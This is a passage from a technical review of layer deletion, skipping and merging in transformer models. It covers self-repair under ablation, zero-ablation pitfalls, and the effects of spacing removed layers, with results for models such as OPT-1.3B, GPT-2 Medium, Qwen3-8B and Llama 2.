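Differences between the six models also help explain why the first layer is special. TabICL and LimiX-2M, which process the table more heavily before the main layers begin, were more robust to losing an early layer. LimiX-16M, which does not use the same preprocessing as LimiX-2M, depended more on its first few layers. This fits the idea that the first layer converts raw input into a form the rest of the network can use, since that layer would matter less if preprocessing had already done the conversion. The models also differ in other ways, so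 this is not a controlled experiment.

Balef and colleagues also show that a logit lens can be misleading. They trained a separate decoder for each layer to turn that layer's hidden states into predictions. These decoders performed well from early layers, where the model's original decoder performed badly. The early layers already contained the information, but in a format that the original decoder could not use.

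They then used the trained decoders to follow what happened after a layer was skipped. Accuracy dropped just after the missing layer and recovered over the following ones, except when the first layer was skipped. From the output score alone, an experimenter would have seen no damage and could not have told whether the missing layer had done nothing or later layers had made up for it.

Another experiment suggests that many of the layers in these models do similar work. Balef and colleagues trained a small model with a single layer that ran six times in a row, and it performed almost as well as a model with six different layers. A single layer that ran once did clearly worse. But the looped model was trained with its layer repeated, so this doesn't mean that the layers of an ordinary trained model are interchangeable.

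### Information that is present, written or needed

The probe and deletion results for language models seem to conflict. Probes read word meaning best from the middle layers, which might suggest that those layers hold it, but deleting one of them does little harm, and less than deleting an early or late layer.

The conflict comes from treating three claims as one: that information is present in the hidden state after a layer, that the layer wrote it, and that the model needs that particular layer to write it. A probe tests only the first claim, and deletion tests something close to the third.

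Suppose each of layers 6 to 15 adds 0.1 along a direction that separates the river sense of "bank" from the financial sense, and a later layer can distinguish the two only if the total is at least 0.6.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Present after the layer? | Yes, 0.5 | Yes, 1.0 |
| Written by the layer? | Yes, 0.1 | No |
| Needed from that layer alone? | No, 0.9 remains without it | No |

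A probe would do best at layers 15 and 16, where the total is highest. Layer 16 would score as well as layer 15 even though it adds nothing about banks, because the residual stream carries the total forward. Deleting any one layer would leave at least 0.9, which is enough for the model to succeed. Deleting five of the ten contributing layers would leave 0.5, and the model would fail.

Balef and colleagues found signs of this kind of accumulation in their tabular models. Probes trained on earlier layers worked better on later layers than the reverse, as one would expect if each layer keeps most of what it receives and adds to it.

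In the first layer, by contrast, word meaning is hard to read, but losing the layer is catastrophic. The model needs this layer for the form of its output rather than for the meaning of "bank". Every later layer depends on that form, including the layers that work out what "bank" means.

The two results can also differ simply because they measure different things. The probe tests ambiguous words, while the deletion score is an average over a million next tokens, few of which depend on the sense of an ambiguous word. A layer that only resolved such words could be essential for predicting those few tokens and barely affect the average. An experimenter could settle this by deleting a layer, retraining the probe on the layers above it, and scoring the model only on sentences where the ambiguous word's meaning determines the next token.

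### Functions that deletion can hide

A layer may do something in the intact model even if removing it does no damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and intervened on attention steps and MLPs separately.

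They measured the importance of each step in two ways. The direct effect is how much the step's own output raises the score of the model's top-ranked token, with everything else unchanged. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the step's output and rerun all later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because it includes any disruption to later layers.

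Two responses in later layers explain the difference. In examples from McGrath and colleagues, replacing the attention output in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which partly cancel attention's contribution to the answer in the intact model, also cancelled less when attention contributed less. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers. The model was trained without dropout or any other random removal of parts, so such training cannot explain the recovery.

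Different causes can produce the same small total effect, as a simplified example shows. Suppose one step writes $x = u$ and a later step responds with $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. If the later step cancels the first by always writing $f = -x$, the output is zero with or without the first step. If the later step instead acts as a backup, writing nothing when $x = u$ and writing $u$ when $x$ is missing, the output is $u$ either way. Deleting the first step has zero effect in both cases, as it would if that step never wrote anything.

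Early layers had the reverse pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct effect. They influence the answer mainly through later layers that use their output, so an importance score based only on direct effects would miss nearly all of their contribution.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but it was partial and very uneven. When they removed the same head, there was almost no self-repair on some tokens, and on others the model did better without the head.

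This unevenness limits how much of a whole model's tolerance self-repair can explain. Self-repair makes a small loss after deletion weak evidence that a layer has no function, but some layers may still contribute little. To distinguish a layer that contributes little from one that later layers compensate for, an experimenter has to measure both what the layer writes in the intact model and how later layers change when it is removed.

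### Zero as an unnatural value

Researchers also call dropping a layer zero ablation, because it sets the layer's update to zero. This is the right test for compression, since the smaller model will run without the layer, but it is less reliable for finding out what the layer does. A layer's update is almost never zero on real text, so dropping it gives the later layers a hidden state that the full model would almost never produce. Some of the damage may come from this unfamiliar state rather than from missing information, which could partly explain the collapse when the first layer is removed.

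Zero ablation can also hide damage, through the final normalisation. When an experimenter removes a head's output, the hidden state usually shrinks. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every score that remains. If $S$ is the divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no other layers respond, Rushing and Nanda show that the score $s$ of the correct token changes by

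$$\Delta s = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)s + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the token's score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss, and no other part of the model has done anything to repair it.

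Rushing and Nanda found that this effect made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect across the models they tested, though they treat the figure as only a rough indication. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the normalisation divisor shrank every time they replaced the head's output with zero, compared with about 91% of the time when they used its output from unrelated text. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or hold the normalisation fixed.

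### Self-repair as an effect of ablation size

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu offer a different explanation for the compensation that remains. They argue that later parts of the intact model already counteract an earlier part in proportion to its signal, and that ablating the earlier part only reduces this counteraction rather than switching the later parts on.

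They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. They could then set such a neuron to any value $v$ and describe the change as a dose:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the opposite statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the signal, and −1 gives the neuron its activation on the opposite statement.

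Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one.

| Value given to the neuron | Dose, true statement | Dose, false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal value | 1 | 1 |
| The midpoint, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The other statement's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −3 | 3 |

Only setting the neuron to the midpoint between its values for the true and false statements removes the signal. Setting it to zero reverses and triples the signal for the true statement, but only triples it for the false one. An experimenter who used zero would describe both changes as deleting the neuron, even though they have opposite effects on the verdict. Setting the neuron to its average over a balanced dataset is close to neutral overall, but can still change the signal a lot for a particular pair of statements.

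Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later neurons, and other single directions in the weights, responded to different doses. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a direction $r$ to the verdict followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A neuron with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes −1.5 in the intact model, which counts against the verdict. It contributes 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 2.5 at a dose of −1. Someone who measured only the intact model and one ablation would see the neuron switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it and might call this repair, although the neuron followed the same rule at every dose.

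The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions that the intervention could affect, and negative for 52 of those 68. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. A neuron that activated only after the signal disappeared would not produce such a line. The change in normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two studies changed different components and used different methods.

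This is strong evidence that much of the apparent self-repair in this task is a steady opposing effect, like that of the late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues saw cancelling less. It is weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of question at one token and chose directions whose weights already pointed to words about truth or falsehood. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, three of the ten attention heads they could affect did not follow the law.

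Even if the explanation holds everywhere, single-layer deletion is no safer as a test of function, because a counterweight hides a layer's contribution just as a backup does. Dropping a whole layer also sets thousands of neurons to zero at once, changing each one's output by a different amount that depends on the input. The small average loss from dropping a middle layer may therefore combine many larger effects that partly cancel.

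## Dropping many layers: evenly spaced, random and in one block

A model that still works after losing any one of its middle layers may fail after losing ten. The damage depends on which layers are dropped and how far apart they are. These two factors are hard to vary separately because changing the spacing also changes which layers are dropped, and some published comparisons of dropping patterns change both at once.

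### A rule for even spacing

Keeping every second layer is simple, but other budgets need a more general rule. Glavas and colleagues use one that works upward from the bottom of the model. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $c$ the number to keep, and $U(l)$ equal to 1 if layer $l$ runs and 0 if the model skips it. The first layer always runs. Every later layer runs only if

$$\sum_{k<l} U(k) \;\le\; (l-1)\,\frac{c}{L}$$

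The left side is the number of layers that have run so far. The right side is the number that would have run by then if they were evenly spaced. A layer therefore runs unless the left side is already greater than the right.

Suppose a model has 24 layers and the budget is 12. At layer 2 the count is 1 and the pace is 0.5, so the model skips it. At layer 3 the count is still 1 but the pace has risen to 1, so the model runs it. This pattern repeats through the remaining layers, so only the odd-numbered layers run.

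| Layers kept | Which layers run | Longest run of skipped layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | All except 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20 and 23 | 1 |
| 12 | 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 23 | 1 |
| 8 | 1, 4, 7, 10, 13, 16, 19, 22 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 7, 13, 19 | 5 |

The rule protects the first layer but not the last. At budgets of 12, 8 and 4, layer 24 never runs.

### Uniform skipping, random skipping and early exit

Glavas and colleagues tested the rule on OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer model from Meta, after fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with example answers. The fine-tuning used every layer, so the model wasn't trained to work with layers skipped. They compared uniform skipping with random skipping, which always kept layer 1, and with early exit. All three methods ran the prompt through the full model and skipped layers only for the generated tokens.

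They used cosine similarity to compare the final hidden state and the intermediate states after layers 1 to 23 with those of the full model. The final state determines the next token. The intermediate states matter because each layer computes its KV cache entries from the state it receives. When a token skips a layer, a common workaround is to copy the state from the last layer that ran and compute the missing keys and values from the copy.

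Uniform skipping produced the final state closest to the full model's. Early exit produced the least similar final state but the most similar intermediate ones, because the two methods introduce errors at different depths. If a token exits after layer 12, its states up to that layer are exact, and its states above are copies that lack the later updates. With uniform skipping, errors start at layer 2 and persist at every later depth, but the final state includes updates from all parts of the model.

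How much the cache errors matter depends on whether all tokens use the same layers. If every token exits at layer 12, no later token reads the cached copies above that layer, but a later token that runs all 24 layers reads upper-layer keys and values computed from a state frozen at layer 12. At budgets of 12 and 16 layers, uniform skipping avoided most of this trade-off on Alpaca, because its intermediate states were about as accurate as those of early exit and its final state was much closer to the original. On a dataset of news summaries, however, early exit still had more accurate intermediate states at a budget of 12 layers.

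The same researchers also scored the generated answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer reappears in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model averaged 0.342 with all 24 layers and 0.249, or 73% of that, with only layers 1, 7, 13 and 19 running. This does not show that four layers alone can retain most of the model's ability, because all 24 had already processed the prompt and the remaining four could attend to the resulting states. ROUGE-L also rewards common words and phrases, so a poor answer can score well above zero.

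The idealised controller that matched the full model with 5.6 layers on average chose among these same budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 24 layers. It gave 69.6% of the prompts only four layers. Even when it was allowed to use all 24 layers for every prompt, it picked a shortened model more than 68% of the time. Much of this could be luck, so it doesn't necessarily mean that most prompts are easy. The controller picked after all the scores were known, and the best of four noisy scores is usually higher than a typical one. Suppose four models all average 0.30, with independent, normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 0.10. Taking the best score for each prompt would give an average of about 0.40, even if no prompt suited one model better than another.

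Glavas and colleagues call this the sampling advantage. They estimated it with a second controller that also saw the scores but could not use fewer layers on one prompt in order to use more on another. The original controller still did better at average budgets between 4 and 12 layers, which suggests that some prompts need fewer layers than others. But the estimate probably understates the role of luck, because at an average budget of 8 the original controller could pick from all four outputs and the second from only two.

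Simple controllers without access to the scores did not learn to choose layers well. The researchers trained a small controller at each layer to decide from a token's hidden state whether to run that layer. They also trained the same controllers on a constant input, so each could learn only how often to skip its layer. The two versions performed about equally well. The controllers, each a single linear map, may be too weak to use the information in the hidden state, but this result gives no reason to prefer them to a fixed pattern.

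### Why random sets do worse

Suppose an experimenter drops 12 of 24 layers at random and protects none of them. The probability that both the first and the last layer survive is

$$\frac{12}{24}\times\frac{11}{23} \approx 0.24$$

About three draws in four therefore lose at least one end of the model. The same calculation gives the probability that a given pair of neighbouring layers is dropped together. There are 23 such pairs, so a random draw removes 5.5 of them on average, whereas alternate dropping removes none. Of the 2.7 million possible draws, only 13 remove no two neighbouring layers, and 55% remove four or more layers in a row.

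Dropping a random set of layers can do harm by removing a critical layer or by opening a long gap. The layer after a long gap receives an input that lacks several updates. Su and colleagues found that removing nearby layers together usually does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately, which is another reason to expect long gaps to be harmful.

Removing a single layer shows the effect of layer choice alone, since it cannot open a long gap. In Pythia-1.4B, Garcia found that removing one random layer raised perplexity by 74.1% on average over five draws, while removing the layer with the lowest Block Influence (BI) raised it by 11.9%.

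The OPT-1.3B test provides evidence for the second effect. Random skipping did worse than uniform skipping even though it always kept layer 1, so losing the first layer cannot explain the difference. Losing the last layer cannot explain it either, because at a budget of 12, random skipping kept layer 24 in about 48% of draws and uniform skipping never did. Even with layer 1 kept, a random draw removes both layers in an average of 5.7 adjacent pairs. Long gaps are the most likely cause, though losing other early layers may contribute, because a random draw removes both layer 2 and layer 3 about a quarter of the time.

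Garcia's results for GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, also suggest that removing layers does less damage when they are spaced apart. Removing five random layers raised perplexity by 99.0% on average, but by only 45.5% when the layers had to be a minimum distance apart. Removing the first layer alone raised perplexity from 19.19 to 9,861, so none of the unspaced draws, which averaged 38.19, can have included that layer. With only five draws, the averages are noisy. In the same test, removing three random layers appeared to do less damage (+24.7%) than removing two (+28.6%).

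### Spacing or choosing the right layers

Garcia's single-author preprint from May 2026 also has the most direct test of whether spacing matters more than the method used to choose layers. The table shows the percentage increase in GPT-2 Medium's perplexity. The swap-based method favours layers whose weights can replace a neighbour's with little change in the predictions.

| Layers removed | Lowest BI | Lowest BI, spaced out | Swap-based | Random, spaced out |
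|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.7 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 21.9 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 40.1 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| 5 | 109.1 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 45.5 |

When two to four layers were dropped, the swap-based method found better sets than spacing alone. When five were dropped, random sets whose layers were far enough apart did better than the swap-based choice and almost as well as the spaced set chosen by BI.

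The unspaced BI set removes layers 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 (Garcia numbers all layers from zero). No two of these layers are adjacent, but the set drops every other layer within a stretch of only nine, and it was the worst of the five-layer sets in the table. So avoiding adjacent gaps is not enough if the model loses more than half of the layers in one region.

The spaced set removes layers 4, 10, 16, 20 and 22. It shares only layer 10 with the other set, and three of the five removals have moved into the top third of the model, so the improvement from 109.1% to 43.7% does not come from spacing alone. Garcia also gives a minimum distance of four for this condition, but layers 20 and 22 are only two apart, so either the list or the stated rule must be wrong. The results support spreading removals over the whole depth, but they are poor evidence for any particular minimum distance.

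The pattern is different in larger models. The next table shows sets of five layers that Garcia removed from Qwen3-8B (36 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers).

| Model | Layers removed | How the set was chosen | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15, 17, 18, 19, 20 | Interchange score, within one region | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 to 21 | Repeated removal tests | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17, 21, 26, 28, 30 | Interchange score, spread out | 55.1% |
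| Qwen3-8B | 7, 12, 17, 22, 27 | BI, at least five apart | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7, 8, 11, 15, 17 | BI | 259.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10, 11, 12, 25, 28 | Repeated removal tests | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 to 11 | Replacement score | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 to 26 | Interchange score | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3, 6, 16, 19, 29 | Random | 142.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 to 6 | BI | 764.7% |

In Qwen3-8B, removing five layers close together in the right region did less damage than removing a spread-out set. Even removing the unbroken block of layers 17 to 21 did less damage than removing five evenly spaced layers. Garcia suggests that the region of this model that tolerates removal may be wide enough to lose several layers.

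That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The 95% interval for the clustered set's perplexity runs from 15.56 to 19.93, and both spread-out sets fall inside it, at 18.79 and 19.45. A paired comparison on the same passages could show a reliable difference, but Garcia does not report one for these sets. A wider search also found a much better set, layers 2, 15, 16, 20 and 26, whose removal raised perplexity by only 20.8%. That figure is too optimistic because the search chose the layers using the same text used to measure the result. When the search chose layers using separate text, the rise was 30.0%, still well below 45.4%. The better set has two adjacent layers and three scattered ones, so it fits neither a rule of spreading removals out nor a rule of keeping them together.

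In Llama 3.1 8B, the damage from dropping a block of layers depends heavily on its position. Dropping layers 7 to 11 did almost exactly as much damage as dropping layers 22 to 26, but dropping layers 2 to 6 did about nine times as much. Those early layers had low BI scores, and so were selected for removal, because they turn the hidden state only slightly.

The random results for this model are harder to interpret because only one set of layers is reported for each, so they appear to be single draws. Removing one random layer raised perplexity by 20.2%, compared with 9.2% for the best choice. Removing three raised it by 40.4%, about the same as the sets chosen by the interchange and replacement scores, and removing five raised it by 142.1%. The three-layer draw consisted of layers 14, 19 and 22, all in the middle or upper part of the model. The five-layer draw included layer 3, which raises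 perplexity by 20.2% when removed alone, and layer 6.

Removing more layers makes this kind of bad luck more likely. The chance of avoiding the first seven of 32 layers is 46% with three random removals and 26% with five. A single draw at each size cannot separate this effect from chance, so these results are weak evidence of how much worse random removal is on average.

The Qwen3-8B random controls also appear to be single draws. The averages for Pythia-1.4B and for unspaced removal in GPT-2 Medium come from five draws each. Garcia does not say how many draws were used for the spaced random sets, or which results used the ten trials mentioned in a general note.

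### Dropping one block

Sun and colleagues skipped a block of layers in the middle of Llama 2 and widened the block step by step. In the 7-billion-parameter model, scores on many benchmarks fell gradually. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models had similar curves of score against the percentage of layers skipped.

The models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so skipping a quarter means skipping 8, 10 or 20, and the number of layers a model can lose grows with its depth. This fits the finding in Pythia models that each middle layer changes the hidden state's direction less when there are more layers. The pattern does not hold equally for every model family. Pythia-6.9B was less robust than Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B to the changes tested.

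Like the spacing comparisons, widening a central block changes two things at once. It removes more layers and also brings the block closer to the sensitive ends of the model. An eventual collapse could come from the number of missing layers, the loss of particular layers near the ends, or both. Separating these causes would require moving a block of fixed size through the model, as Garcia did on a small scale with three blocks in Llama.

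To place their block, Gromov and colleagues compute an angular distance for every run of $n$ layers, where $l$ is the first layer in the run:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

The distance is 0 if the two states point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. They measured it at the last token of each text, because only that token's state can depend on the whole text. They then averaged it over many texts and removed the block with the smallest distance. In most of the seven models they tested, this was a block of deep layers that ended before the last layer. Blocks that included the last layer had the largest or nearly the largest distances.

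They tested the models mainly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. They also measured next-token prediction loss. They evaluated some models with no training after the layers were removed, and others after healing, the brief fine-tuning described earlier.

| What they tested | Without healing | After healing |
|---|---|---|
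| MMLU | Stays fairly stable, then falls sharply to guessing | Same pattern, with the fall slightly later |
| Next-token loss | Rises sharply at about the same point as MMLU falls | Rises slowly and steadily, with no sudden change |
| Removing the deepest layers except the last, without measuring distance | MMLU falls quickly and loss rises quickly | Almost as good as the block with the smallest distance |

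MMLU scores fell sharply once about 45–55% of layers were removed from the Llama 2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. Healing changed these thresholds only modestly. The models can therefore still answer such questions after losing a large block of layers, even without healing, although a stable multiple-choice score can hide damage to longer, generated answers.

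The last row of the table fits Hinostroza and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning hides differences between layers. The position of the block made a large difference without healing and almost none after it. Gromov and colleagues argue that healing mainly repairs the mismatch where the two remaining parts of the model meet, rather than adding new knowledge. This is plausible, since the same brief training made up for the loss of two differently placed blocks.

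Fine-tuning does not always restore performance after layers are removed. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned shortened versions of Llama 2 7B on science exam questions, performance improved if less than 30% of the layers were missing and got worse if more were. They trained all the weights on one task, whereas Gromov and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on general web text. Either the choice of weights or the training data could explain the different results.

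None of these experiments compares a block with an evenly spaced set of the same size. Su and colleagues' exhaustive search comes closer. Without a repair, the best large sets it found were always made up of separate runs of layers rather than one block, so the blocks Gromov and colleagues removed were probably not the least harmful sets of their size before healing.

### Models trained to tolerate gaps

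If a model is trained with some layers missing, the input a layer receives when the layers just before it are dropped is less unfamiliar. LayerDrop (Fan et al.) switches off random layers during training, so each layer learns to work with inputs from several different predecessors. The user can later choose a shorter model.

Liu, Meng and Zhou (2024), in *Accelerating Inference in Large Language Models with a Unified Layer Skipping Strategy*, instead train the model with the same fixed pattern of skipped layers that it uses at inference. Their method, Unified Layer Skipping, always keeps the first and last layers and evenly spaced layers between them. The prompt, however, still goes through every layer.

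The model is BLOOMZ-7B, which has 30 layers, numbered 0 to 29. To halve the number of layers, the method keeps the even-numbered layers from 0 to 26, plus 29. To keep a third, it keeps every third layer from 0 to 24, plus 29. In the second pattern, keeping the last layer creates a gap of four layers, 25 to 28, just below it.

Liu and colleagues compared this pattern with three others on Alpaca. Skipping the top layers gave the highest loss, and skipping the bottom layers gave a slightly lower one. Even spacing had a lower loss than either at every speed they tested. It did about as well as a greedy search that repeatedly removed the layer whose removal did the least harm.

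The greedy search did not choose evenly spaced layers. When it removed half the model, it kept the first six layers, the last six and only three in between, which left two gaps of six layers each. At a target of one third, it removed layers 4 to 18 as one block. Greedy selection and even spacing gave similar losses despite their very different patterns, and both kept the first and last layers. The comparison with top and bottom skipping therefore exaggerates the value of even spacing, because skipping the top or bottom layers also removes one end of the model.

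The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The full model scored 23.83, and the evenly spaced version with 15 layers scored 21.23. A version with early exit scored 17.82, although it used more layers, 18.2 on average. The gap was wider at higher speeds, where even spacing scored 14.78 with 6 layers and early exit scored 10.02 with an average of 7.1 layers.

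At half depth, a model trained with LayerDrop scored 17.12. Running the prompt through all the layers raised the score to 19.28, which is another reason not to attribute all of OPT-1.3B's remaining ability to its four remaining layers. Combining LayerDrop with Unified Layer Skipping gave the best result, 22.19, so training with randomly dropped layers helped even when the layers dropped at inference were evenly spaced.

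These models show that the damage from removing layers depends partly on the inputs the remaining layers received in training. Like healed models, they cannot show which layers an ordinary model needs.

### When even spacing wins

Even spacing is the best-supported choice when a frozen model must lose a large share of its layers and there is no time to test each one. It keeps the gaps between remaining layers short and avoids the bad selections that random dropping can produce. The strongest evidence from frozen models comes from OPT-1.3B, where Glavas and colleagues removed half the layers or more. The evidence from GPT-2 Medium, where spacing showed an advantage with a fifth of the layers missing, is weaker. The Qwen3-8B results do not contradict this, because five layers are only 14% of that model, and one region of it may tolerate losing all five.

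The first and last layers need separate protection. In Qwen3-8B, removing only layer 35, the last one, raises perplexity by 72.3%, and removing only layer 6 raises it by 73.9%. At half depth, the uniform rule would keep this model's even-numbered layers and drop layer 35. Shifting the pattern by one would keep layer 35 but drop layers 0 and 6. Either alternating pattern drops at least one of these three layers, but an experimenter who has measured the effect of removing each layer can make exceptions for them.

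With enough testing, an irregular set of dropped layers is usually better. The best sets in both 8-billion-parameter models mixed adjacent layers with isolated ones. There is much less reason to spread the gaps out when linear maps are used to repair the model, as Su and colleagues did, because each extra gap needs another map to approximate the missing layers.

The advantage of spreading removals out in OPT-1.3B and GPT-2 Medium fits the suggestion by Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues that layers may form groups with different functions. In Qwen3-8B, however, removing all of layers 17 to 21 harmed the model no more than removing five evenly spaced layers, so layers 17 to 21 are unlikely to form a group whose function the rest of the model cannot do without.

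## Merging the weights of several layers into one

Merging is meant to keep part of what dropping a layer discards. The ideal merger of two neighbouring layers would add what the pair adds, $g_1(x) + g_2(x + g_1(x))$, but it has only one layer's worth of weights.

### Averaging and adding differences

Let $\theta_l$ stand for all the weights of layer $l$. For two neighbouring layers, plain averaging gives

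$$\theta^* = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_l + \theta_{l+1})$$

Averaging assumes that weights at the same position do the same job in both layers. Even when they do, averaging offers little advantage over deletion. If the two layers are identical, their average is the same layer, so merging them produces exactly the model that deleting one would. In the earlier example, where two layers each add a tenth of their input, the pair turns 1 into 1.21, while the averaged layer turns it into 1.10, the same result as deleting one layer.

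Averaging two layers into one can beat deleting one of them only if the layers differ. Suppose layer 1 adds 0.1 along one direction and layer 2 adds 0.1 along a perpendicular one. If the layers are linear, their average adds 0.05 along each direction, which leaves an error of about 0.07 relative to running both layers. Deleting either layer leaves an error of 0.10.

Yang, Cao and Zhao (2024), in *LaCo*, use a different rule. They take one layer as a base and add to it the differences between the next $m$ layers and that base:

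$$\theta_l^* = \theta_l + \sum_{k=1}^{m}(\theta_{l+k} - \theta_l)$$

The idea is that the base holds what the layers have in common and the differences hold what is specific to each. Collecting the terms gives

$$\theta_l^* = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\theta_{l+k} - (m-1)\,\theta_l$$

With $m = 1$, the result is $\theta_{l+1}$, so "merging" two layers means deleting the first. With $m = 3$, the setting for Llama 2 7B, the result is $\theta_{l+1} + \theta_{l+2} + \theta_{l+3} - 2\theta_l$, so the base layer's weights are subtracted. If the four layers' weights were unrelated and of similar size, each merged matrix would be $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$ times as large as an original one.

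LaCo works down from the top of the model. It tries a merge, runs a few sentences through the merged and original models, and compares their final hidden states. For Llama 2 7B, it keeps the merge if the average cosine similarity is above 0.65, which corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees.

Yang and colleagues justify the rule partly on the grounds that the weight matrices of neighbouring layers are close together, generally at a distance of no more than 200. But in a matrix of 11,008 by 4,096 weights, a distance of 200 means a typical difference of 0.03 per weight. Two unrelated matrices would be just as far apart if their weights had a typical size of 0.021, which is ordinary for a model this wide.

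They also merged groups of four layers between layers 10 and 19, and the merged layer's output had a cosine similarity of at least 0.996 with the output of the last layer in the group. This is also weak evidence, because the hidden states of neighbouring layers in the middle of the model are already nearly parallel, so a merged layer that added almost nothing could score close to 1.

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, also add parameter differences to a base layer, but vary the size of the group. A window starts near the top of the model and expands one layer at a time until the final hidden state differs too much from the original. The next window starts where that one ended. As published, the procedure keeps the merge that failed the similarity test rather than the last one that passed, so the threshold does not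 guarantee a minimum similarity.

Ding and colleagues chose this design because CKA showed blocks of middle layers with similar hidden states. They left the first two layers and the last one unmerged because these resemble the others least. But a high CKA score does not mean that the weights of two layers correspond position by position.

### Concatenating the most important channels

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Layer as Puzzle Pieces*, propose CoMe, which selects weights from each layer without adding or averaging them. A channel here is one input to a weight matrix, together with the column of weights that it multiplies. CoMe scores channel $i$ by how much the output would change, on average, without it:

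$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,|x_i|\sum_k |w_{ki}|\,\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the channel's value and $w_{ki}$ is the weight that connects it to output $k$. The merged matrix consists of the highest-scoring columns of each layer, placed side by side, and has the same size as one original matrix. The share of columns that comes from layer $t$ depends on its Block Influence (BI):

$$r_t = \frac{\mathrm{BI}_t^{\,p}}{\sum_i \mathrm{BI}_i^{\,p}}$$

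If two layers have BI scores of 0.04 and 0.02, the first supplies two thirds of the columns when $p = 1$ and four fifths when $p = 2$. As $p$ grows, the rule gets closer to deleting the layer with the lower score. CoMe merges two layers at a time until the model is small enough.

| Rule | Result for two layers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Half of each weight from each layer | Weights at the same position do the same job |
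| LaCo | The second layer, unchanged | With three or more layers, the same as averaging |
| Sliding-window merging | One of the two layers, unchanged | With three or more layers, the same as averaging |
| CoMe | The top channels of each layer | A fraction of the channels does most of the work |

### Averaging two layers of GPT-2 Medium

Garcia averaged layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, the pair that looked most interchangeable in the replacement test. Perplexity rose by 677.1%, to about 149, whereas deleting layer 5 raised it by only 5.1%. The KL divergence from the original model was 1.85, about 51 times the figure for replacing one of the layers with the other. Five merges raised perplexity by 3,110.1%, compared with 48.7% for deleting five well-chosen layers.

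Garcia doesn't make clear whether the averaged layer ran once or twice. Garcia introduces it as a possible single-layer replacement, which suggests one run, but also writes of replacing both layers with it, which could mean a copy in each position. The conclusion is the same either way, because other tests on this pair cover both cases. If the average ran once, the model was one layer short, and deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by only 5.1%. If it ran twice, both positions used the same weights, and tests that did this with layer 4's weights and layer 5's weights raised perplexity by 6.6% and 5.5%, respectively.

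The harm must therefore come from the averaged weights themselves. Using them also seems to be worse than deleting the layers. Deleting layers 2 and 3, the most damaging two-layer deletion in the same comparison, raised perplexity by 63.2%, less than a tenth of the increase from averaging one pair.

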